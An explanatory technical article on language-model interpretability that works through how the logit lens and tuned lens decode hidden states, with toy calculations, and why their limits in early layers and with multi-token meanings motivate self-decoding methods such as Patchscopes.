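# Why the limits of the logit lens and tuned lens led to self-decoding methods such as Patchscopes

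## How do the logit lens and the tuned lens turn a hidden state into words?

A large language model predicts how a text continues. Between the input and the prediction, it computes many long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which people can't read directly. Interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, has several tools for turning hidden states into something readable. One of the simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. It takes the model's last step, which converts the final hidden state into scores for words, and applies it to hidden states from the middle of the model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, added a small trained correction for each layer to create the tuned lens.

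The logit lens and the tuned lens both turn a hidden state into scores for single vocabulary items. In 2023 and 2024, researchers began inserting a hidden state into a second run of the model and having the model describe it in ordinary text. Patchscopes, a 2024 framework, treats the two lenses as special cases of that operation. Understanding why researchers wanted this change requires knowing what the lenses compute and a little about how these models work.

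### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which are often words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which nostalgebraist first tried the logit lens, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each input token, the model looks up a vector called an embedding and adds information about the token's position in the text. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries.

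The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The largest GPT-2 has 48, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, put the usual range at 12 to 96 or more. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes weights for that position and every earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in proportion to the weights. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At "it", the weights on "chicken" and "road" are both high because "it" could still refer to either, so the vector there includes information from both. The second part, a feedforward network, processes each position separately.

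Attention is the only mechanism that moves information between positions, and it lets one vector hold information about much more than its own token. Halfway through the model's layers, the vector at "it" may contain some information about a chicken, a road and a failed crossing.

A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer. Write h(l) for the hidden state after layer l. Neither attention nor the feedforward network overwrites this vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so a whole layer comes down to

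h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where F stands for everything the layer computes, including what attention brings in from earlier positions. (F is a different function in each layer.) If one applies the rule repeatedly, the hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state, a vector of 1,600 numbers, into a prediction. It first normalises the vector. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Next the model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of 1,600 numbers for every vocabulary token. A token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised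 hidden state, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A token scores high when its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state. In GPT-2 and many other models, W_U reuses the numbers of the embedding matrix, which turns input tokens into vectors.

The last operation, the softmax, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives 50,257 probabilities that add up to one. These are probabilities for the *next* token, so the vector that starts at the bottom of the model as the embedding of the fifth token ends at the top as a prediction of the sixth.

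A probe is a classifier trained on hidden states to predict labels chosen in advance, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's sentiment. High accuracy means that the information can be recovered from the hidden state, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it does not mean the model uses that information. In *Lenses*, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) distinguish lenses from probes because a lens reuses the model's own output step and needs no preset list of labels.

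Patching means replacing a hidden state in one run of a model with a vector from another run, then letting the rest of the computation continue. Suppose one prompt is a happy customer's review and another is an angry customer's. If patching a vector from the happy run into the angry run makes the output friendlier, the vector held information about mood that the model uses.

### The logit lens

A model normally performs the final normalisation and the unembedding once, at the top of the stack. The logit lens performs them at any layer one likes:

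LogitLens(h(l)) = W_U · Norm(h(l))

A softmax then turns the scores into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The logit lens needs no training or data collection, and anyone with the model's weights can implement it in a few lines of code. The results usually appear in a grid with token positions along one axis and layers along the other, and each cell shows the top-ranked token.

Under the residual rule, the final hidden state equals h(l) plus the sum of what the remaining layers add. The logit lens leaves that sum out, or, as Belrose and colleagues put it, sets it to zero. The resulting distribution is therefore what the model would predict if every later layer added nothing to the residual stream, which is also how *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it.

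Researchers use the formula in slightly different ways. The survey by Barez and colleagues omits the normalisation when writing the formula, for brevity. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count characters, applies whichever normalisation the model has. It also takes readings between attention and the feedforward network within a layer, to find where the model suppresses a correct answer it has already computed. Researchers who know which intermediate result to expect can look up the probability of that token instead of looking at the top-ranked one, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) does for models that work through a polynomial step by step.

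It is a little surprising that the logit lens works, because during training the model applies the unembedding matrix W_U only to hidden states from the final layer, and the training objective does not require layer 20 to be readable this way. nostalgebraist illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily and later layers account for the rotation. The outputs would be identical and no information would be lost, but the lens would produce gibberish because the directions in the middle layers would no longer match the rows of W_U.

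The residual rule is one of two features of real transformers that work against such rotations. A layer's output is its input plus an update F, so a layer that adds nothing leaves the vector unchanged, and this is the easiest behavior for a layer to learn. To rotate the whole space, a layer would have to learn an F that cancels the old vector and writes in a new one. By default, then, a direction means roughly the same thing at layer 21 as it did at layer 20.

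The other feature is weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the model's weights. Because the weights are squared, one big change adds more to the penalty than many small changes with the same total. If a single layer makes a change of size 1, the penalty is 1; if ten layers each make a change of size 0.1, the penalty is ten times 0.01, or 0.1. Training therefore tends to spread a computation over many layers, each of which moves the vector a little closer to the output. Together, the two features suggest, but don't guarantee, that the middle layers use much the same basis as the last one and hold something like an unfinished version of the final prediction. How well this holds varies between models, and the lens did much worse on some later families than on GPT-2.

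### A small example by hand

This example uses a toy model with made-up numbers. Its hidden states have three entries, and its vocabulary has four tokens: "thing", "jazz", "trumpet" and "piano". The prompt is "Miles Davis plays the", which a Northeastern University course page uses to introduce the logit lens. To simplify the arithmetic, the model uses RMSNorm, a common alternative to layer normalisation that divides the vector by the square root of its average squared entry. The RMSNorm here has no learned scale.

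Suppose the hidden state at the last position, after some middle layer, is (1, 5, 7). The squares are 1, 25 and 49, their average is 25, and the square root of that is 5. Dividing by 5 gives the normalised vector (0.2, 1.0, 1.4). The row of W_U for "jazz" is (0, 2, 1), so the score of "jazz" is 0 × 0.2 + 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.4 = 3.4. The same calculation gives 2.8 for "thing", 1.4 for "trumpet" and −0.2 for "piano". The softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives about 30.0, 16.4, 4.1 and 0.8. These add up to 51.3, so the probability of "jazz" is 30.0 divided by 51.3, or 58%.

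Suppose the remaining layers together add (6, 0, −6). The final hidden state is then (7, 5, 1), which normalises to (1.4, 1.0, 0.2). The same four rows now give a different order.

| Token | Row of W_U | Score at the middle layer | Probability | Score at the final layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thing | (0, 0, 2) | 2.8 | 32% | 0.4 | 2% |
| jazz | (0, 2, 1) | 3.4 | 58% | 2.2 | 14% |
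| trumpet | (2, 1, 0) | 1.4 | 8% | 3.8 | 70% |
| piano | (1, 1, −1) | −0.2 | 2% | 2.2 | 14% |

At the middle layer the lens prints "jazz", but the model's actual output is "trumpet". The lens prints "jazz" because, of the four rows, the one for "jazz" has the largest dot product with (0.2, 1.0, 1.4). The lens can only rank these four tokens, so it would still have printed one of them even if the hidden state had encoded "an American musician of the twentieth century".

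### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on a stretch of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3, and printed the top guess at every other layer for twenty consecutive tokens. The general pattern, from the bottom of the model to the top, went from nonsense to shallow guesses to better ones. A shallow guess is a word of the right kind, with the right part of speech or register, that is otherwise wrong. Not every position showed all the phases.

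The individual cells show that the readings converge on the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. After "GPT-3, an", the early layers gave "enormous" and "massive", which are reasonable descriptions of GPT-3. After "an aut", a middle layer gave "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million" and later a comma. The true continuation was "billion", but the later reading was accurate because GPT-2 did predict a comma.

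The top guess is only one token in a distribution over 50,257, so nostalgebraist also examined the distributions in other ways. One was to track the rank of the token that the model finally predicts at each earlier layer. In most cases, it ranked near the top by the middle of the network, even where it was not yet first. Another was to compute the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between each layer's distribution and the final one. This divergence fell smoothly from layer to layer. The later layers seemed to be refining a guess that was already fairly good.

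After the very first layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input, and the early readings almost never showed the input token. nostalgebraist had expected the readings to change gradually from the input token in the first layers to the next token in the last. Some early readings were nonsense, such as "Garland" at a position where nothing in the text suggested it.

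Readers of the post then pointed out that KL divergence is not a true distance, and that measuring everything against the output had exaggerated the jump. Measured against the input, the jump after the first layer was still there but much smaller. The input had not vanished, because its token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of fifty thousand, below the part of the ranking that people look at but far from the bottom.

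One test sentence began with the remark that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, then repeated the phrase "when people say" to introduce what they mean at other times. GPT-2 correctly predicted a second "plasma" after the repeated phrase, but the word appeared in the lens output only in the very last layers. The model must have had the word available somewhere to copy it, and at the position of the first "plasma" the input token stayed unusually high in the rankings through the layers. Attention may have fetched the word to the second position only near the end, in which case the middle hidden states there did not contain it and the lens output was accurate. Or those states may have contained the word in a form that does not line up with the row for "plasma", and the lens missed it. The lens output alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because the word would be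 missing from the top of the list in both cases.

nostalgebraist was careful about this from the start. The post calls the method a lens because it is one way of extracting information among others, and expects the hidden states to hold further information that scores over tokens will not reveal. Six years later *PatchLens*, a project that adapts these tools for non-experts, gives users much the same warning. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which is different from what the model will say or what it uses internally: later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information on which the model depends may never rank first at all.

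The 2020 evidence was also thin by the standards of a paper: one model family, a handful of passages and some striking plots, with no error rates. Still, it showed that intermediate hidden states in GPT-2 often make sense when read as unfinished predictions, and this finding started a line of research.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues set out from the weak spot in the formula, the decision to treat all the remaining updates as zero. Zero is an arbitrary value. If the later layers add much the same large vector to every hidden state, then the final normalisation and W_U always work on vectors that contain it, and a hidden state without it is unlike anything they meet in normal use. The obvious repair is to add a constant vector b(l) that stands in for what is missing. This corrects an average error but does nothing about directions. If the basis shifts gradually with depth, so that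 a feature lies along one direction at layer 10 and a somewhat different one at layer 40, a matrix A(l) has to turn the first into the second. With both repairs the formula is

TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) h(l) + b(l))

This map is affine, meaning that it multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant. Each layer l has its own pair A(l) and b(l), which Belrose and colleagues call the layer's translator because it translates from that layer's basis to the basis the output step uses. Training starts with A(l) as the identity matrix and b(l) as zero, which makes the tuned lens identical to the logit lens.

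In the Miles Davis example, suppose that the layers above the middle one add (4, 2, −6) on average over many prompts, although they add (6, 0, −6) on this one. Let b be that average and leave A as the identity. The hidden state (1, 5, 7) becomes (5, 7, 1), which normalises to (1.0, 1.4, 0.2). The scores are now 3.4 for "trumpet", 3.0 for "jazz", 2.2 for "piano" and 0.4 for "thing", and the softmax puts "trumpet" first with 49% and "jazz" second with 33%. The scores changed only because b is a better estimate of what the later layers would have added to the same hidden state.

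Nobody sets A and b by hand, of course. Training finds them by minimising the KL divergence between the distribution p that the model finally outputs and the distribution q that the lens gives at layer l:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when tokens that are likely under p are unlikely under q. In the toy model, with logarithms to base 2, the plain logit lens is 2.25 bits away from the final distribution, almost entirely because it assigns "trumpet" a probability of 8% where the model assigns 70%. The corrected lens is 0.15 bits away. Training repeats this comparison over a large amount of text and adjusts the translators to reduce the average divergence, while the model stays frozen.

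Training the translators takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues trained them for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, some 65 million tokens in all, taken where possible from the held-out part of the model's own training data. A full set took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. One reason is that the lens keeps the model's own W_U instead of learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer. For the largest GPT-2, the matrix A(l) has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, about 2.6 million, while a new unembedding matrix would have 50,257 × 1,600, about 80 million. When Belrose and colleagues tried learning a new unembedding, it needed considerably more training and often gave worse predictions. Translators also transfer between models to some extent. Those trained on LLaMA 13B, a base model, worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as translators trained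 on Vicuna itself.

Unlike the logit lens, the tuned lens has trained translators, which might rely on features that the model itself ignores, as a probe can when those features predict its label. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in hidden-state space whose removal changes the tuned lens's output the most. They then removed the same directions from the model's hidden states during a run and measured how much the model's own output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small open model, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. This is good evidence that the lens uses features the model relies on, at least in that model. However, both effects were measured on the next-token distribution, so the test doesn't cover features that matter for something else.

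The loss imposes the same restriction, because training compares only the lens's next-token distribution with the model's at the same position. Belrose and colleagues deliberately chose the model's final distribution as the target. It acts as a soft label, as in distillation, where a small model is trained to imitate a large one. Training therefore doesn't reward the translator for extracting information beyond what the model uses in its own prediction, whereas training a probe on human labels does. This is an advantage for someone who wants to watch a prediction take shape.

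Training the tuned lens to match the model's final output makes it less useful for finding out what else a hidden state contains. Consider the hidden state at "Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the". It may well carry the information that he was American and led a quintet, but the model's next token at that point is probably a verb. The translator can discard "American" without increasing its loss, because the model's output gives that word almost no probability. Moving "American" to the top of the list would take probability away from the verbs and increase the KL divergence, so the loss penalises the lens for displaying such knowledge. Better optimisation strengthens the effect, since a perfect tuned lens would print the model's final output at every layer. Barez and colleagues similarly object that the learned maps can hide intermediate steps of a computation behind something that resembles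 the final answer. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 variant, abandons this training target.

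## Why do these lenses fail in the early layers?

In the first layers of many models, the logit lens produces tokens unrelated to the text. The tuned lens does better there, but its predictions are still poor. For example, when applied to the hidden state at "the" in "Miles Davis plays the", a few layers up from the bottom, a lens may rank "trumpet" far down its list of predictions. There are three possible reasons for this, and each calls for a different remedy.

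The vector may already encode the prediction "trumpet", but along a direction that doesn't match the row for "trumpet" in the unembedding matrix W_U. The remedy is to translate the vector, as the tuned lens tries to do. Alternatively, the vector may mostly hold information about the input, such as that this token is "the", that it comes fourth, and that a verb precedes it. In that case, decoding the next token is the wrong approach, but a method that decodes information about the input might work well. It's also possible that attention hasn't yet brought anything about Davis to this position, so the model hasn't computed a prediction for any decoder to read. The only remedy then is to look at a later layer.

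These reasons can all apply at once. A vector can hold a faint prediction in an unfamiliar basis along with a lot of information about the input, so the question is how much of the failure each reason explains.

### Predictions in another basis

Most of the evidence for a mismatched basis dates from 2023, when Belrose and colleagues ran the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021 with 32 layers. On the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They used a modified logit lens that runs the model's last layer on the hidden state before the unembedding. nostalgebraist had proposed this change in 2021 after finding that the plain version failed on the GPT-Neo models. The tuned lens gave sensible predictions at lower layers on the same text. A translator doesn't change with the text, so any sensible variation in its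 output from one text to another must come from the hidden states. The hidden states therefore held at least some of the information that the logit lens failed to decode.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the bias of the logit lens. They averaged the probability that it gives each token over a large sample of text, then did the same for the model's final output. An unbiased lens could still be wrong at individual positions, but the two averages would agree for every token. The KL divergence between the two averaged distributions was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens that the model predicts about a sixteenth of the probability they should have, on a geometric average. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size from one family, are 0.0068 bits apart.

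This kind of bias makes it hard to treat the readings from successive layers as a belief updated on new evidence, because a rational forecaster's estimates shouldn't move in a predictable direction. For example, if the lens at layer 10 always gives commas too little probability, we can predict that their probability will rise in later layers.

The lenses fail partly because a few entries of the hidden state vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two of these outlier dimensions. One outlier can affect every score through the final normalisation. In the toy model, the normalisation divided the hidden state (1, 5, 7) by 5. With a fourth entry of 100, it would divide by about 50, making the other three entries a tenth as large. If the outliers are present at some layers and absent at others, the output step receives numbers on a scale it doesn't normally handle.

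The rest of the vector also changes with depth, which is called representation drift. Belrose and colleagues removed the outliers and compared the covariance matrices of the hidden states at different layers, which record which entries tend to rise and fall together. The further apart two layers were, the less alike their matrices, and the final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. A translator trained for one layer usually works almost as well on neighbouring layers, and the penalty for moving it is smaller where the covariance matrices are more alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). This is what one would expect if the basis shifts a little at each layer.

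### How much the translator repairs

Researchers usually measure improvement in a lens by its perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the lens's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. In the 2023 experiments, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B. Its perplexity tended to fall from layer to layer, and it was much less biased than the logit lens. On BLOOM 560M, it also outperformed the logit lens, whether or not the lens kept the model's last layer.

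*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports accuracy at each layer of a 12-layer model, measured over 204,800 tokens. Accuracy is the share of positions at which the top-ranked token was correct. The last column below divides the tuned lens's gain over the logit lens by the gap between the logit lens's accuracy and the model's final accuracy of 39.0%.

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Share of the shortfall repaired |
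|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% | 19% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 16.2% | 25% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% | 43% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% | 63% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% | – |

Translation repairs most of the logit lens's shortfall near the top of this model but only about a sixth of it at the bottom, where the lens most needs repair. Even that sixth may overstate the improvement. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that "the" makes up 4 to 5% of tokens in English Wikipedia, so a lens that always printed "the" would score several per cent without using the hidden state.

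Something similar seems to happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer production model from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on this model and found that none gave meaningful readings in roughly the first third of its layers. The tuned lens's matrix A(l) was effectively the identity there, so its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b(l), which doesn't depend on the text. Removing b(l) made the two lenses' outputs almost the same.

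A little algebra shows why training would produce this. Suppose the translator finds nothing useful in the hidden state, so that it has to give the same distribution q for every text. Write p̄(v) for the probability that the model's final output gives token v, averaged over all texts. The average loss is then

average of KL(p ‖ q) = constant − sum over all tokens v of p̄(v) · log q(v)

where the constant doesn't depend on q. This is smallest when q equals p̄. A tuned lens that has learned nothing about the text in front of it can thus still beat the logit lens, simply by printing the model's average output, and it will be perfectly unbiased. So lower perplexity and lower bias in the earliest layers are weak evidence that the lens has translated anything.

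For the first few layers, the results from Sonnet 4.5 count against the standard view that the tuned lens reveals factual information emerging much earlier in the network than the logit lens suggests. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this view, which has support in later layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the tuned lens raised a lens-based score for geography facts from 0.260 to 0.698 at layer 22 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

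### Hidden states about the input

Some early readings are wrong about the next token but accurate about the hidden state. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often ranked the *input* token first in more than half the layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small Meta model, both from 2022. This rarely happens with GPT-2. Where W_U reuses the embedding matrix, any remnant of a token's embedding has a large dot product with that token's own row, so the lens easily detects it. But GPT-2 reuses its embedding matrix too, so this can't be the full explanation.

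Input tokens and predicted tokens look the same in the lens's output. "The" at layer 5 might be left over from the current word or a prediction of the next one, and which is more likely depends on the model and the layer.

It makes sense that early layers hold information about the input, because the model has to work out what the text means before it can continue it. The first hidden state encodes little more than its token's identity. Apart from any positional information, "Paris" starts as the same vector in a text about France and in a text about Texas, and attention has to bring in the words that show which city it is. Early layers also have to rejoin words that the tokeniser has split. Factual knowledge comes in later. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier work that locates it in the feedforward networks of the middle layers.

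Gurnee and colleagues observed part of this process without using a lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's embedding with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. Using sixteen pairs of countries in forty sentences, they measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the hidden states for the two unmixed versions. In the early layers, its position changed roughly in proportion to the weights. From about a third of the way up the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the weights changed. The early layers seem to represent the input roughly as given, before later layers resolve it into one interpretation. This evidence is indirect, since real text never contains half of one country and half of another, and nonlinear layers might push any mixture towards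 one side.

An older experiment suggests that the first layer processes the raw embeddings in a way the rest of the model depends on. Belrose and colleagues took Pythia 6.9B and replaced each of its 32 layers in turn with one that passes the vector on unchanged. Replacing the first layer did serious damage, while replacing any other single layer hardly affected perplexity.

The textbook gives a more geometric explanation of why input information is hard to see. A hidden state at layer 2, for example, may store positional information that is orthogonal to W_U, meaning that its dot product with every row is zero. This can only be loosely true, because GPT-2's W_U has far more rows than a hidden state has entries, so hardly any direction is orthogonal to all of them. The lens then ranks tokens by small, more or less accidental dot products.

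### Predictions not yet computed

Gupta and colleagues argue that early hidden states mostly lack the context needed to predict the next token, so the best available guess is a common word. They ran the tuned lens on Wikipedia passages in GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early top tokens had changed by the last layer.

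The logit lens shows the opposite, ranking rare tokens highest in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably just because most tokens in the vocabulary are rare. An odd reading like "Garland" in GPT-2 is about what a random draw from the vocabulary would produce.

The tuned lens itself might favour common words, because they contribute so much to its training loss. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a new set of translators in which "the" counted for a thousandth of its normal weight, and "the" was still the second most common top token in the early layers. They conclude that the preference for frequent tokens reflects what the early hidden states contain. The result is evidence against a simple training artefact, but it doesn't show that the model is making a guess at that point, since the algebra above leads to common words whenever the hidden state gives no clue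 to the next token. On either interpretation, the translators extracted little from those states that was specific to the next token.

Token frequency can also make early readings look better than they are. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens at layer 0 of GPT-2 small gave the model's eventual top token a median rank of 43. After the author subtracted a constant in the output step that correlates with token frequency, the median rank worsened to 910. The test used only 60 prompts. The same caution applies to another of Gupta and colleagues' findings, that determiners such as "the" first reach the top of the tuned lens's list at around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns and verbs take until nearly layer 20. If a lens outputs "the" by default in early layers, it will be correct there whenever the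 model's final prediction is "the".

Better evidence comes from a patching test that uses no lens. Gupta and colleagues gave the model a sentiment question, answered "positive" or "negative", and took the hidden state at the position where the answer comes. They patched it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with a letter. When they patched later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". So the early hidden state at that position had not fixed even the kind of answer to give, and later layers could still determine it from the rest of the prompt. The early state may still have weakly favored "positive", with attention to the multiple-choice question then outweighing it.

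This test also gives some independent support to the tuned lens. In three of the four models (all but Llama 3 8B), the switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked the valid options above everything else.

The early layers still make some progress towards the next token. Belrose and colleagues compared each layer's update in Pythia 6.9B with the direction in which the prediction loss rises fastest. At every layer, the update pointed away from that direction at least 95% of the time. The alignment was slight, with cosine similarities never above 0.05 in magnitude, but it was far stronger than random vectors with as many dimensions would show.

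### The error that remains after translation

The tuned lens's loss compares only next-token distributions, so the error that remains at a layer doesn't show how much the model still has to compute, or how much information about the input the hidden state holds. For example, one version of the hidden state at "the" might record every earlier word in the sentence, before the model has connected any of them with what comes next, while another records only the current token. The tuned lens would print the same common words for both, with the same error.

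Telling these explanations apart requires testing the hidden state directly for information about the input, for instance with a probe trained to identify the previous word or its part of speech. If the probe succeeds where the tuned lens fails, the hidden state was informative and the lens tested for the wrong thing. If a range of such probes also fails, it becomes more likely that the hidden state held little information.

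The remaining error doesn't rule out a mismatched basis either, because the translator can only correct for affine changes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens and found that they detected information at earlier layers than the logit lens, but a gap remained between what linear and nonlinear methods could detect. Some of the information was apparently present in a form that no single affine map could align with W_U. Gurnee and colleagues leave the same question open for Sonnet 4.5, whose early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or may hold such content in a geometry that their lens cannot read.

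Whether information is present in another form or not yet computed also depends on how powerful the decoder is. The model's remaining layers are a kind of decoder that turns the early hidden state, together with whatever attention fetches from other positions, into a prediction. Another decoder with as many layers and access to the same positions could output "trumpet" from layer 3, but it would have computed the answer itself.

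## What can a ranked list of single tokens not express?

Even in the layers where a lens works well, its output format limits what it can show. A lens gives each token in the vocabulary one score, and people usually read the top few. Much of what a hidden state might hold doesn't fit this format. The tokenizer of Meta's 2023 open model Llama-2-7b splits the word "Northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so W_U has no row for the whole word. A hidden state may also hold a landmark's location at a point where the text continues with "is", and the top tokens may then include "is" but not the location. And a reader who sees "dog", "bites" and "man" in the list can't tell which of the two did the biting.

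### Why one list per position is not enough

More lists could help show phrases of several tokens, but separate lists lose information even if each is perfectly accurate. A second lens could predict the token after next and a third the one after that, and the top tokens read in order might spell out a phrase. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained separate predictors of this kind, among other methods.

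Suppose that, after "He is from", one hidden state leads the model to continue with "New York" half the time and "San Diego" the other half. A second hidden state leads equally often to "New Diego" and "San York". The two states have no continuation in common, but both produce the same lists, with "New" and "San" at 50% each for the first position and "York" and "Diego" at 50% each for the second.

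| Continuation | First state | Second state | Product of the two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| San Diego | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| New Diego | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| San York | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The probability of a pair of tokens is

P(t1, t2) = P(t1) · P(t2 | t1)

where the last factor is the probability of the second token given the first. The list for the second position contains something else:

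P(t2) = sum over all tokens t1 of P(t1) · P(t2 | t1)

This sum averages over every possible first token, so it no longer shows which second token belongs with which first. Multiplying the two lists gives P(t1) · P(t2), which equals the true joint probability only if the tokens are independent. In this example, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the product is exactly 1 bit for either state. That bit tells us whether the names are paired in the usual way or swapped. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) derives the same kind of average and points out that the problem remains even for a predictor of unlimited capacity.

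This is a practical problem for diffusion language models, which fill in several masked tokens at once. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "He is from" followed by two masked tokens. Filling both at once can produce "San York", but the same model gives valid pairs when it fills them one after the other. The model had learned which tokens go together, but this was lost in the output format when it filled both at once. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) made the same point earlier about translating "Thank you" into German. A system that picks each word independently can't allow both "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" without also allowing "Danke Dank".

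The top tokens of separate lists can even spell a phrase that the model would never produce. Suppose a state leads to "Harry Potter" with probability 40%, "Star Wars" with 35% and "Clone Wars" with 25%. "Harry" tops the list for the first token with 40%, and "Wars" tops the list for the second with 60%. Reading the top entries together gives "Harry Wars", an example from *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

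A lens could avoid the problem by scoring every pair of tokens, but with GPT-2's vocabulary that would take 50,257 squared, or about 2.5 billion, scores for just two positions. Generation needs far fewer scores. The model picks a first token, adds it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the second token given the first, so a five-token phrase needs only five distributions. If the model picks "New" first and can still attend to the hidden state, the next distribution puts "York" at 100% for the first state and "Diego" at 100% for the second.

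Generation has its own drawbacks. Each run shows only one continuation, so it takes many samples to learn that "San Diego" was just as likely as "New York". And because "York" often follows "New", the model might write "New York" from a hidden state that held only "New". The output "New Diego" would be much better evidence that the second word came from the hidden state.

### Evidence for units larger than a token

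W_U has no rows for units larger than a token, but this matters only if models form such units. Early layers combine the pieces of a word or name into one representation, a process researchers call detokenization. This should happen mostly at the last piece, because a position can't attend to later tokens. In "The Space Needle", for example, the text up to "Space" could still continue with "Station".

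Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked for traces of this process in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At every layer, they trained linear probes on a token's hidden state to identify that token, the three before it and the one after it. If the hidden state at "Wars" stored the name piece by piece, a probe there should recover "Star". They tested the probes on the names in factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", using 5,063 prompts that Llama-2-7b completed correctly.

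At the last token of a name, the probes quickly became unable to identify the preceding tokens, and even the current one, in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. The same drop occurred at the last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. Feucht and colleagues call this erasure and interpret it as a by-product of the model replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. They also checked whether the drop came from training the probes on too few names. This seems unlikely, because the effect was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of the same names, and sequences from names were about as common in the training data as other sequences.

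Feucht and colleagues had less success listing the larger units. They scored a sequence of tokens higher when information about tokens inside it disappeared between layers 1 and 9, and lower when the lost information was about tokens outside it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, 44.9% of which were multi-token words or named entities. But it found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of about 900 sequences were words or entities. Others were phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income", which might be real units for a model whose vocabulary is four times as large as Llama-2-7b's, or might be errors. The researchers acknowledge that there is no reference list of a model's internal units to check against.

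In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether the last token of a word represents the whole word. They made nonwords by shuffling the tokens of 10,000 multi-token English words, while keeping typical word endings last. A simple classifier on the last token's hidden state in Llama2-7B could barely tell words from nonwords in the first layers, but reached 89% accuracy at layer 13. On the second-to-last token of longer words, it reached only 61%. If the classifier had merely detected tokens that often occur together, it should have done well there too.

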